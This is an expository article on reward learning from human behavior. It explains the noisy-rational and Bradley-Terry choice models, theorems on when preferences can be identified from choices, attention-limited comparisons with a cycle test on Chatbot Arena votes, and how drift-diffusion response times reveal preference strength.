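# Cognitive Models of Deliberation and the Inference of Preferences from Human Behavior

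## How reward learning turns human choices into values

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates what people value from what they do or which options they say they prefer. It produces a reward function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes people value more. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to score well on that function. They learn the function from people because reward functions written by hand tend to work badly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of training a robot to clean a table. A programmer would have to define cleanliness in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

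People make mistakes, so reward learning needs a model of how values turn into choices. The usual model is a single formula in which people choose better options more often and err at random. Mathematical psychologists have more detailed models, in which a person gathers evidence, compares attributes, shifts attention and eventually stops deliberating. Whether reward learning should adopt these models is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what they would be used for.

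### Demonstrations and comparisons

Suppose someone in muddy boots walks from the kitchen to the front door and takes a longer route to avoid the rug. The walk is a demonstration, a sequence of actions from which an observer can infer goals or values. Most observers would conclude that the walker wanted to reach the door and keep the rug clean. Software for learning from demonstrations infers goals and values in a similar way, by searching for reward functions that would make this route a sensible choice among all the possible routes.

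A comparison is a judgment of which of two or more options is better. A chatbot user who wants to decline an invitation might see two draft replies and click on the one they like more. Comparisons are often easier to give than demonstrations, since a person can recognize a good backflip by a simulated robot without being able to steer the robot through one. Christiano and colleagues relied on this when they showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a neural network reward function to the contractors' choices while an agent trained to maximize that reward. The agent learned most of the tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback. Developers of language models adopted the method, using pairs of written answers instead of clips.

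Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options. The person sees both options in a comparison, but in a demonstration the set is implicit and contains every path the person could have taken. In their example of a small grid with a rug, a comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out reward functions under which walking over the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. One demonstration rules out more, because the rejected alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. However, someone has to guess the implicit set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. For example, if a person never noticed a shortcut, software that counts it as a rejected option will infer a dislike the person doesn't have.

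### The noisy-rational formula

The standard link from values to choices is the noisy-rational model, which the literature also calls Boltzmann-rational. The probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$$

The probability that a person chooses an option is exp(β × reward) for that option, divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

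An observer can apply the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices, and the assumed β determines how strongly a single choice counts as evidence. Suppose there are only two routes, and ignore the added distance. The observer thinks the walker is equally likely to be indifferent to the rug or careful, where a careful walker gets one extra unit of reward from going around it. With β = 1, an indifferent walker goes around half the time and a careful walker 73% of the time. Seeing the walker go around once then raises the observer's probability that the walker is careful from 50% to 59%. With β = 5, a careful walker almost never steps on the rug, and the same observation raises the probability to 67%.

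With two options the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

The log odds of choosing A over B equal β times the difference in reward. If people choose A 70% of the time, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85. With β = 1, A is worth 0.85 units more than B. With β = 2, the same split would mean a difference of 0.42. The choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference, so most work on comparisons sets β to 1, which sets the unit of reward. Adding the same constant to both rewards also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

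The number 0.85 is a claim about preference strength, meaning how much better A is and not merely that it is better, and it leans entirely on the assumed pattern of errors. Christiano and colleagues already found the plain formula wanting here. People seem to err at some constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random. That small change moves the inferred strengths, and most of all at the top of the scale (β = 1 throughout):

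| Share choosing A | Reward difference, plain formula | Reward difference, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | no finite value |

Language-model developers use the Bradley-Terry form at scale. A neural network scores each answer, and training adjusts the network so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) calls this the most common type of reward model and describes the formula as "a useful approximation of human preferences". Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but many of them still use the formula. In the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) show that Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, derives its training objective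 from Bradley-Terry.

For demonstrations, researchers often apply the formula at every step. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) scores each action by the total reward expected to follow from it, then multiplies the probabilities of the steps. The usual form of this model assumes that people know exactly where each action leads and make errors only in choosing actions. This is a strong assumption for tasks that require planning, such as moving house.

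### Where the formula comes from

The noisy-rational formula comes from psychology and statistics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option form in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess Elo ratings work on the same principle, converting the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce developed the general version later in the 1950s. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human movement for robots, derives the formula from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that each option has a desirability and that its share of choices equals its desirability divided by the total for all options. The derivation also assumes that desirability is an exponential function of reward.

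The axiom does not specify what the reward measures. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) keeps the exponential rule but replaces the summed reward of a clip with regret, roughly how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best available.

Jeon and colleagues justify the noisy-rational formula using bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and brainpower. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon and colleagues represent a satisficer as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall, so they select the pattern with the greatest entropy, which builds in the least information beyond the shortfall. By a known theorem, this pattern is the noisy-rational formula. Each ε corresponds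 to one β, and β grows without limit as ε shrinks to zero.

This is a good argument for using the formula when the average shortfall is all one knows about a person's errors. It gives no reason to think that human errors have this shape, and someone who knew more about them could use that knowledge to derive a different distribution. The argument also applies to only one set of options at a time. The chooser above, who picks the worse of two options 30% of the time when they differ by 0.85, loses about 0.26 on average. To have the same average loss on a pair of options that differ by 4, this person would need a β of about 0.67 instead of 1. But standard practice, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to treat β as one fixed number.

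### What the formula assumes

The usual model treats values as fixed. It assumes that the reward of A exists before anyone asks the question and does not depend on the other options, the wording of the question or how long the person thinks. When the data come from many people, the model also gives all of them the same values. A 70/30 split could come from one wavering person or from ten people of whom seven always choose A, and the formula assigns a reward difference of 0.85 in both cases.

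The formula also makes error depend only on the gap in value. If two forty-page contracts differ in value by 0.85, people should choose the worse one exactly as often as they would with two ice creams that differ by 0.85. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gaps add up to 1.69 and A should beat C 84% of the time. The formula therefore rules out cycles, in which C usually beats A. Raheja and Pochhi report that human preferences do contain cycles, which they say arise because different attributes dominate in different comparisons.

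With three or more options, the formula also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. The odds of A against B are exp(β × (reward of A − reward of B)), which does not include C. *LESS is More* addresses the best-known problem with this assumption, the duplicates problem. Suppose the walker values going round the rug and going over it equally, and so chooses each half the time. If a second way round is added, a hand's breadth from the first, the formula gives each of the three paths a probability of one third. The total for going round rises to two thirds, even though the two ways round are practically the same. Paths through a room have endless near-copies, so this problem comes up constantly in robotics.

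Regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes another option more likely to be chosen, is weaker than constant odds. Constant odds imply regularity, because if a new option takes some share of the choices and the old options keep their proportions, each old option's share must shrink. Regularity does not imply constant odds, as random-utility models show. In these models, a person's values vary from moment to moment, and the person always chooses the option they value most at that moment. An option that ranks first among three would also rank first if one of the others were removed, so adding a third option can only take choices away from the first two, and regularity holds. The odds between the first two can still shift, for instance when the third is a near-copy of one of them. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, say that neither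 regularity nor "independence from irrelevant alternatives" implies the other, but they use the latter name for a looser condition on pairwise choices.

If adding a third option changes the odds between the other two, that counts against the noisy-rational formula. A violation of regularity counts against every random-utility model whose values do not depend on the menu. The attraction effect is one such violation, in which adding an inferior option raises the share of the option it resembles.

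### Process models and the calls for them

A process model describes the steps by which a person reaches a choice, so it can predict more than how often each option is chosen. In the best-known example, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence for one of two options builds up until it reaches a boundary, and the model gives probabilities for response times as well as choices. Other process models follow a person's attention from one attribute to the next, so adding option C can change the odds of choosing A over B. In both kinds of model, the causes of errors can differ from one choice to another. Someone in a hurry and someone who barely prefers A might both choose A 60% of the time, but the first will answer faster. These two cases could not be distinguished in the records that Christiano and colleagues kept, because each record contained a pair of clips and a judgment but not the contractor's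 response time, which was typically three to five seconds.

Several researchers have asked for models of this richer kind. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe engineers who ask them for the most up-to-date model of human behavior in a usable format and learn that none exists. They want such a model to be accurate and to generalize to new situations. A catalogue of known biases can be accurate in the situations where psychologists observed them, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. Ho and Griffiths recommend combining the framework of Jeon and colleagues with findings from cognitive science. They also concede that an engineer may care less about the exact mechanism than about good predictions.

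Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call for models that vary with the person and the context and that change over the course of an interaction. They acknowledge that the simple formula persists because it keeps learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make learning harder. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that random noise cannot represent systematic mistakes. They favor resource rationality, which explains many mistakes as the sensible use of limited thinking time and would give more weight to decisions people reached after longer deliberation. They also doubt that any reward function can fully represent a person's values, since some values may not trade off against each other. If they are right, a better model of choice would fix only part of the problem.

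All three are reviews or position papers, and the case for switching has to come from evidence elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "improve"

A richer model might predict people's choices better, recover their values better, or improve the behavior of AI systems trained with it. Writers easily confuse these possibilities, but a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

Prediction is the easiest to measure, because the researcher can hold back some choices and count how many the model gets wrong. Ho and Griffiths describe a series of studies on choices between gambles. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing psychological theory, though a mixture of classic theories did equally well with far less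 data. A network that maps two gambles directly to a choice rate could predict best without containing any number for how much a person values either gamble, which would leave a reward learner with nothing to maximize.

Recovering values means getting the estimated reward function closer to the true one. In a simulation, the researcher wrote the true reward function and can check the estimate against it. With real people, the true function can't be observed, so the check needs a substitute, such as a careful rating on another day. Researchers also have to choose which values to aim for, because what moved the person at the moment of choice may differ from the deliberative reward, the value they would assign after taking in all the relevant information. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) introduces a model that allows for systematic mistakes and that predicted human behavior better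 than the noisy-rational formula did. The paper concludes that the model "should lead to better reward learning algorithms as well", but leaves the test to future work. That may well be right, but a model flexible enough to fit the behavior might fit it equally well under several different reward functions, so better prediction might not improve recovery.

A more accurate reward function does not always improve a system's behavior. A system that always takes the top-scoring option needs only the ranking, so a correction from 0.85 to 0.96 would not change what it does. The strengths of the preferences also matter when a system has to weigh a likely small loss against an unlikely large one. Sometimes a less accurate reward function trains a better agent. Christiano and colleagues found that, on some of their tasks, agents trained on human feedback outperformed agents trained on the task's real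 reward. They suggested that human feedback can give a better-shaped reward.

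## What choices alone can and cannot reveal: the theorems

With real people, nobody can check an inferred reward function against the true one, but we can still ask whether it is identifiable, meaning that enough data of some kind would determine it. If it isn't, more data of the same kind won't solve the problem, and anyone who arrives at a single answer has supplied part of it by assumption. Most of the theorems below assume the observer knows exactly how often a person would make each choice, so the limits apply to process models as much as to the noisy-rational formula.

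### Values and the way a person pursues them

In a simple card game, two cards lie face up. The player takes one, the opponent gets the other, and the higher card wins. One player takes the lower card every time and loses every round.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behavior like this into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including every bias, bad habit and lapse. An observer sees only what the two produce together, and many pairs produce the same thing:

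| Reward function | Planner | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth 1 | Picks the worst option | Wants to win and gets it backwards |
| Losing is worth 1 | Picks the best option | Wants to lose and is good at it |
| Everything is worth 0 | Takes the lower card regardless | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Taking the lower card is worth 1 | Picks the best option | Likes low cards |

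All four pairs predict the lower card in every round, so watching more rounds can't separate them. Any reward function fits these choices if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and takes the lower card. Other games or extra tests, such as offering the player $100 to win, don't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already let the observer know what the person would do in every possible situation. Whatever an assistant does with this evidence, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

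Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the shortest program for any pair that fits produces the behavior, so a program for the behavior alone is hardly any longer. Adding "ignore the reward and do this" or "give 1 point for doing this" takes only a few more lines. The last two rows of the table are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behavior, however complicated. The first two rows differ by a pair of minus signs, and a program that picks the highest number is as long as one that picks the lowest, so preferring short programs can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

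The argument requires a programming language in which the basic operations are short, and the further claim that a sensible account of a person is longer than the silly ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much a sensible account must specify, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the shortest program for someone's behavior might well contain their values and their planning, since these produced the behavior. The sensible account would then be as short as the silly ones. Equal length would still give the observer no reason to pick the sensible account, and the problem of opposite values doesn't depend on the conjecture.

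Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People use such assumptions all the time. If the card player's opponent is a five-year-old, most onlookers will guess that the player is losing on purpose. The noisy-rational formula is also a normative assumption, because it fixes the planner. So is a process model. Even if a drift-diffusion model fit the card player's choices and response times perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether the drift toward the low card reflects a wish to lose or a misunderstanding of the rules.

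### When the model of the chooser is slightly wrong

Suppose the observer accepts this and commits to a model. No model of human behavior is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from demonstrations. They measure the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0, where it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true one, to 1, where it ranks them in the opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions score about 0.5.

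If a person follows the noisy-rational formula with the same β for every choice, software that assumes the wrong value of β will still rank the rewards correctly. For example, if the person's β is 1 and the software assumes 5, the inferred rewards are one-fifth of their true size, but their order is correct.

Other mistakes have no such protection. A model is continuous if small changes in reward produce small changes in behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that for every continuous model, even a tiny difference between the person's behavior and the model's prediction, whatever its cause, can make the inferred ranking the reverse of the true one. The noisy-rational model is continuous. For example, someone who prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate by 0.01 should choose vanilla 50.25% of the time at β = 1. If a habit of reaching to the left lowers that to 49.75%, the formula gives a preference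 for chocolate. The mistake matters little if the person hardly cares about flavors, but it could matter a lot if the choices are close to even for some other reason.

The results on discounting are more surprising. A person who discounts the future gives less weight to later rewards, and the usual model multiplies the weight by a fixed rate at each step. Suppose someone with a rate of 0.9 is indifferent between walking straight home and stopping at a café, but the software assumes a rate of 0.89. A reward function that gives 0 for everything fits this behavior. So does one that gives 89 for entering the café and takes away 100 on the next step, because 89 − 0.89 × 100 = 0. At the person's real rate, however, the second function values the stop at 89 − 90 = −1, which makes it worse than walking home. Multiplying the rewards by a hundred would also multiply the error by a hundred.

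Mistakes about where actions lead have a similar effect. A commuter who believes that a shortcut is clear half the time would be indifferent to it if a clear road were worth 10 and a blocked one −10, or if those values were swapped. But if the shortcut is really clear 60% of the time, it is worth 2 on average under the first values and −2 under the swapped ones.

Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible for either kind of mistake, however small the mistake is. The proofs cover every model in which canceling adjustments like these leave behavior unchanged, including the noisy-rational model and perfect rationality. The result on discounting also requires that actions affect what happens next. The adjustments exist even when the model is exactly right. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who knows the discount rate and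 where every action leads can still recover rewards only up to a bonus attached to each state, which the person gains on arrival and loses on leaving. These bonuses are harmless unless the discount rate or the environment turns out to be different.

The theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if the inference would go well for almost all others. The café example needed a reward of 89 and a penalty of 100 to create an error of 1, and an observer might reasonably rule out such values in advance. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true one remains in the set. The theorems also don't establish how large a typical error is. Skalse and Abate's longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*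 (2024), cites an empirical study in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them.

A more realistic model can also leave more of a person's preferences undetermined. Psychologists have evidence that people discount hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward *t* steps away by something like 1 + *t*. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for working out and 30 for the benefit afterwards. From home, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, the workout is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person may well go home. Skalse and Abate show that even if the observer has a correct model of people who discount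 this way, their behavior generally doesn't contain enough information about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy, meaning the best course of action in every situation.

### Close calls and hidden differences

Comparisons avoid the complications of planning, but they have a similar problem with attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from rational inattention, a theory from economics in which finding things out is costly. A person weighs the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information, and sometimes decides with only a vague idea of the options. If the cost is proportional to the amount of information gathered, the log odds of the person's choice take a simple form:

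$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

R is the deliberative reward. β<sub>AB</sub> measures attention to the difference between A and B. It plays the same role as the rationality parameter but can vary from pair to pair. The default, η<sub>AB</sub>, is a pull toward one option that doesn't depend on the difference in reward. In the original theory, it comes from what the person expected before looking. Xing also uses it for effects of order and formatting, so the general formula is an assumption that the theory motivates but doesn't strictly imply. With no defaults and equal attention to every pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

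The formula separates two reasons why people might split almost evenly. Suppose that raters compare two birthday poems of nearly equal quality, where the difference in deliberative reward is 0.1 and attention is 1. They also compare two fluent answers to a medical question, one of which gives a dangerous dose. The difference between the answers is 2, but few raters check the dose, so attention is only 0.05. In both cases the log odds are 0.1, so 52.5% choose the better option. Xing calls the poems hard because close and the medical answers hard because hidden. A Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same small difference in reward.

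Low attention also makes each judgment less informative. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of judgments needed to tell which option is better, assuming there is no default and the amount of attention is known. For the medical answers, keeping the error rate to 5% or less takes at least 325 judgments. If attention were 1, the bound would be 2. If the raters' attention is unknown, even a million judgments wouldn't show whether the pair was close or hidden.

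### The cycle test and a reversed ranking

Choices alone can sometimes reveal unequal attention. If each option has a single score and the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their scores, then the log odds must add up to zero around any cycle. For three options, the sum is (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A), which is zero. Xing also proves the converse, that if the sum is zero around every cycle of compared options, some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly, and this set is unique apart from an added constant.

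Passing the test doesn't mean the scores are right. Suppose raters favor answers with bullet points by a fixed amount. This default adds the same bonus to the score of every answer that has them, so it cancels around every cycle. The Bradley-Terry model would fit perfectly, but its estimate of each such answer's value would include the bonus.

When the test fails, developers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model, and Xing gives an example where it goes wrong. Options A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but attention varies between pairs, and ε is a small number:

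| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better option if ε = 0.1 | Difference in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% | 10ε/3 |

The majority is right every time. Around the cycle, however, the log odds add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores can match them all. When the log odds are small, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is approximately the same as finding the scores with the smallest total squared error. With C's score set to 0 and equal numbers of judgments for each pair, the scores minimize

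$$(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_B - 5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$$

The solution is r<sub>A</sub> = 8ε/3 and r<sub>B</sub> = 10ε/3, so the model ranks B above A. At ε = 0.4, Xing finds the same order without the approximation.

The reversal happens because the data contain two kinds of evidence about A and B. The direct comparison puts A ahead by ε. The comparisons with C put B ahead by 4ε, since raters easily see that B beats C but barely notice that A does. The fit gives the direct evidence a weight of two thirds and the indirect evidence a weight of one third, which leaves B ahead by 2ε/3. These weights depend on how many judgments the developers collected for each pair. If they had collected more than twice as many for A against B as for each of the other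 pairs, the fit would have put A first.

A more flexible model wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. The proof takes one line. Choose any rewards and any amounts of attention, then set each default to whatever remains:

$$\eta_{AB} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

The result reproduces the data exactly. In the example with ε = 0.1, someone could claim that the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2 and that attention is 1 for every pair. These values would fit the data if the defaults were 1.1 for A over B, 2.1 for A over C and 1.5 for B over C. This is the card player's problem again, with the default acting as a planner that ignores rewards.

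If defaults are ruled out, the option that most people choose must be the better one. Choices then determine the ranking of every compared pair with a clear majority, but not how much better one option is than the other. In the example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit the choices as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, with different amounts of attention.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena and from response times

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the total, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Random variation alone makes the sums around cycles differ from zero, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times.

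In the real votes, 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could account for it. The simulated votes averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models. The excess was largest for coding questions, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, though this could be chance (p = 0.088). Xing sees the pattern as consistent with limited attention, since code is hard to evaluate. But there was no excess for mathematical questions, which are not much easier to check.

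This is decent evidence against an exact Bradley-Terry model of the votes, but the departure is small, and attention may not be the cause. The votes came from many people asking different questions. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain how pooling people who disagree can produce cycles. Suppose three attentive people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB and always choose accordingly. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so the log odds add up to about 2.08 around the cycle. Raheja and Pochhi's explanation, that different attributes dominate in different comparisons, would also fit the Arena votes.

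Xing's second study uses an experiment that recorded response times as well as choices. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference between the bars was known. The slope relating this difference to the log odds of a person's choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the same difference affected some people's choices much more than others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and by how much, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about the size of the difference alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

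People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. Each extra second spent looking at a bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in quality. Looking may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were already leaning toward. Judging angles also differs greatly from judging essays, where people might answer slowly only because the essay is long.

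### What could restore identification

All these proofs leave some part of the model unrestricted, so the obvious response is to restrict it. If attention is equal for all pairs and there are no defaults, the Bradley-Terry model recovers deliberative rewards up to the usual choice of scale and zero point. A weaker assumption could be, for example, that attention depends only on the length of the answers. The inferred rewards are then only as reliable as the assumption, and the model may fit the choices equally well whether or not the assumption is true.

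Prior beliefs can also help an observer choose between explanations that predict the same behavior, but watching more of that behavior won't change the relative odds. An observer who starts out thinking the card player is nine times as likely to want to win as to want to lose will still think so after a thousand games. This may be fine for a person watching a friend, but when a system learns from millions of strangers, somebody has to choose the prior and defend it.

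Another approach is to run experiments in different environments, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes can potentially identify what a single environment leaves open. This requires people's values to stay the same across environments, which is doubtful if people construct their preferences when asked, as some laboratory experiments suggest. Success also depends on the kind of bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers AI systems that learn from their users and shows that some biased users are indistinguishable from unbiased ones in every environment. A series of interventions with no reward at stake can reveal confirmation bias, which depends on what the user currently believes, but can fail to reveal biases that distort every action in the same fixed way.

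Sometimes the reward is obvious and the observer can learn about the planner instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving in a game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. If the observer assumes this reward and restricts what the player might believe, they can infer the player's beliefs from the player's choices. Some attempts to learn people's biases from demonstrations also rely on tasks with known rewards. The biases then have to carry over to tasks with unknown rewards.

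Absolute judgments can also supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that an answer's value varies around an average, following a bell curve. Comparisons can't determine both the averages and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper adds two absolute judgments, each recording whether an answer clears a fixed threshold. If an answer clears the first threshold, set at 0, 84% of the time and the second, set at 1, 50% of the time, its average value and standard deviation must both be 1. This result assumes that the bell curve is correct and that the thresholds mean the same thing for every answer.

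Some purposes don't require full identification. A reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability reproduces a person's behavior perfectly, whatever their real values are. That may be enough for software that only has to imitate them in a familiar setting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also describes results showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits, while others are not. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparison data in practice identify reward differences only among the kinds of answers that people actually compared.

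Finally, an observer could look at how the person reached the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls a bet from Bob. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice may want his money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. The two motives assign exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same call. An observer who could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner would find the first explanation much more plausible. But the observer would need to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards, Bob and winning. Response times are much easier to collect than thoughts, and inferring preference strength from them also requires assumptions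 about what makes a person slow.

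## What response times add: proofs and simulations

According to the drift-diffusion model, people are slow to choose when two options are close in value, because evidence for either one builds up slowly. If that's right, response times contain information about preference strength that choices lack. Most work on this idea consists of proofs that assume the model and tests on simulated people who follow it.

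### The drift-diffusion model step by step

Suppose someone is choosing between an apple and a cookie. In the simplest version of the model, the evidence starts at zero, and after *t* seconds it is

$$E(t) = vt + W(t)$$

The drift, *v*, is the value of the apple minus the value of the cookie. *W*(*t*) is noise, a continuous random walk with mean zero and standard deviation √*t*. The person takes the apple if the evidence reaches the boundary at +*a* first and the cookie if it reaches the one at −*a* first. The boundaries are farther apart for a more cautious person.

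Two short calculations give the choice probabilities and the average time. The first uses the quantity exp(−2*vE*), which starts at 1. Its expected value stays at 1, because the noise raises it exactly as fast as the drift lowers it. If the person takes the apple with probability *P*, then at the moment of decision

$$P e^{-2av} + (1-P)\,e^{2av} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

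For the second calculation, the noise averages out to zero, so the average evidence at the moment of decision is *v* times the average time. It is also *aP* − *a*(1 − *P*), which equals *a* tanh(*av*). (The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape.) Therefore

$$\text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

If the options are equally good, the mean time is *a*².

In this model, the log odds of taking the apple are 2*av*, so ignoring the response times gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model with a rationality parameter β of 2*a*. A person who seems more rational, with a higher β, is only waiting for more evidence before choosing.

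Response times matter most when choices are nearly unanimous. With a boundary of 1, raising *v* from 2 to 3 increases the share choosing the apple only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but it cuts the mean time from 0.48 seconds to 0.33. Times can also separate strong preferences from caution. A hasty person with *a* = 1 and *v* = 2 chooses the apple as often as a cautious one with *a* = 2 and *v* = 1, because the product of *a* and *v* is the same. But the cautious person takes 1.93 seconds on average, four times as long.

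### From average times to preference strength

If we record a choice of the apple as +1 and of the cookie as −1, the second calculation gives a simple identity:

$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}}$$

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to turn preference learning into linear regression. Suppose a snack's value depends only on how sweet and how salty it is. One pair of snacks differs by a unit of sweetness, and its mean choice of 0.964 divided by its mean time of 0.482 gives a ratio of 2. Another pair differs by a unit of sweetness and a unit of saltiness, and its ratio is 3. A unit of sweetness is then worth 2 and a unit of saltiness 1. With more pairs than features, least squares finds the weights that fit best. The weights are divided by the person's boundary, which doesn't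 change the ranking of the snacks.

Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. A skip rate near 100% reveals little about how much they dislike each one, but the speed of the skip does. Their formulas for large samples also show how much information the times add. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed to estimate *v* with a standard error of 0.2, if the boundary is known to be 1:

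| Value difference, *v* | Share choosing the better option | Mean decision time (seconds) | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 60 | 33 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 354 | 52 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 2,534 | 75 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 138,000 | 125 |

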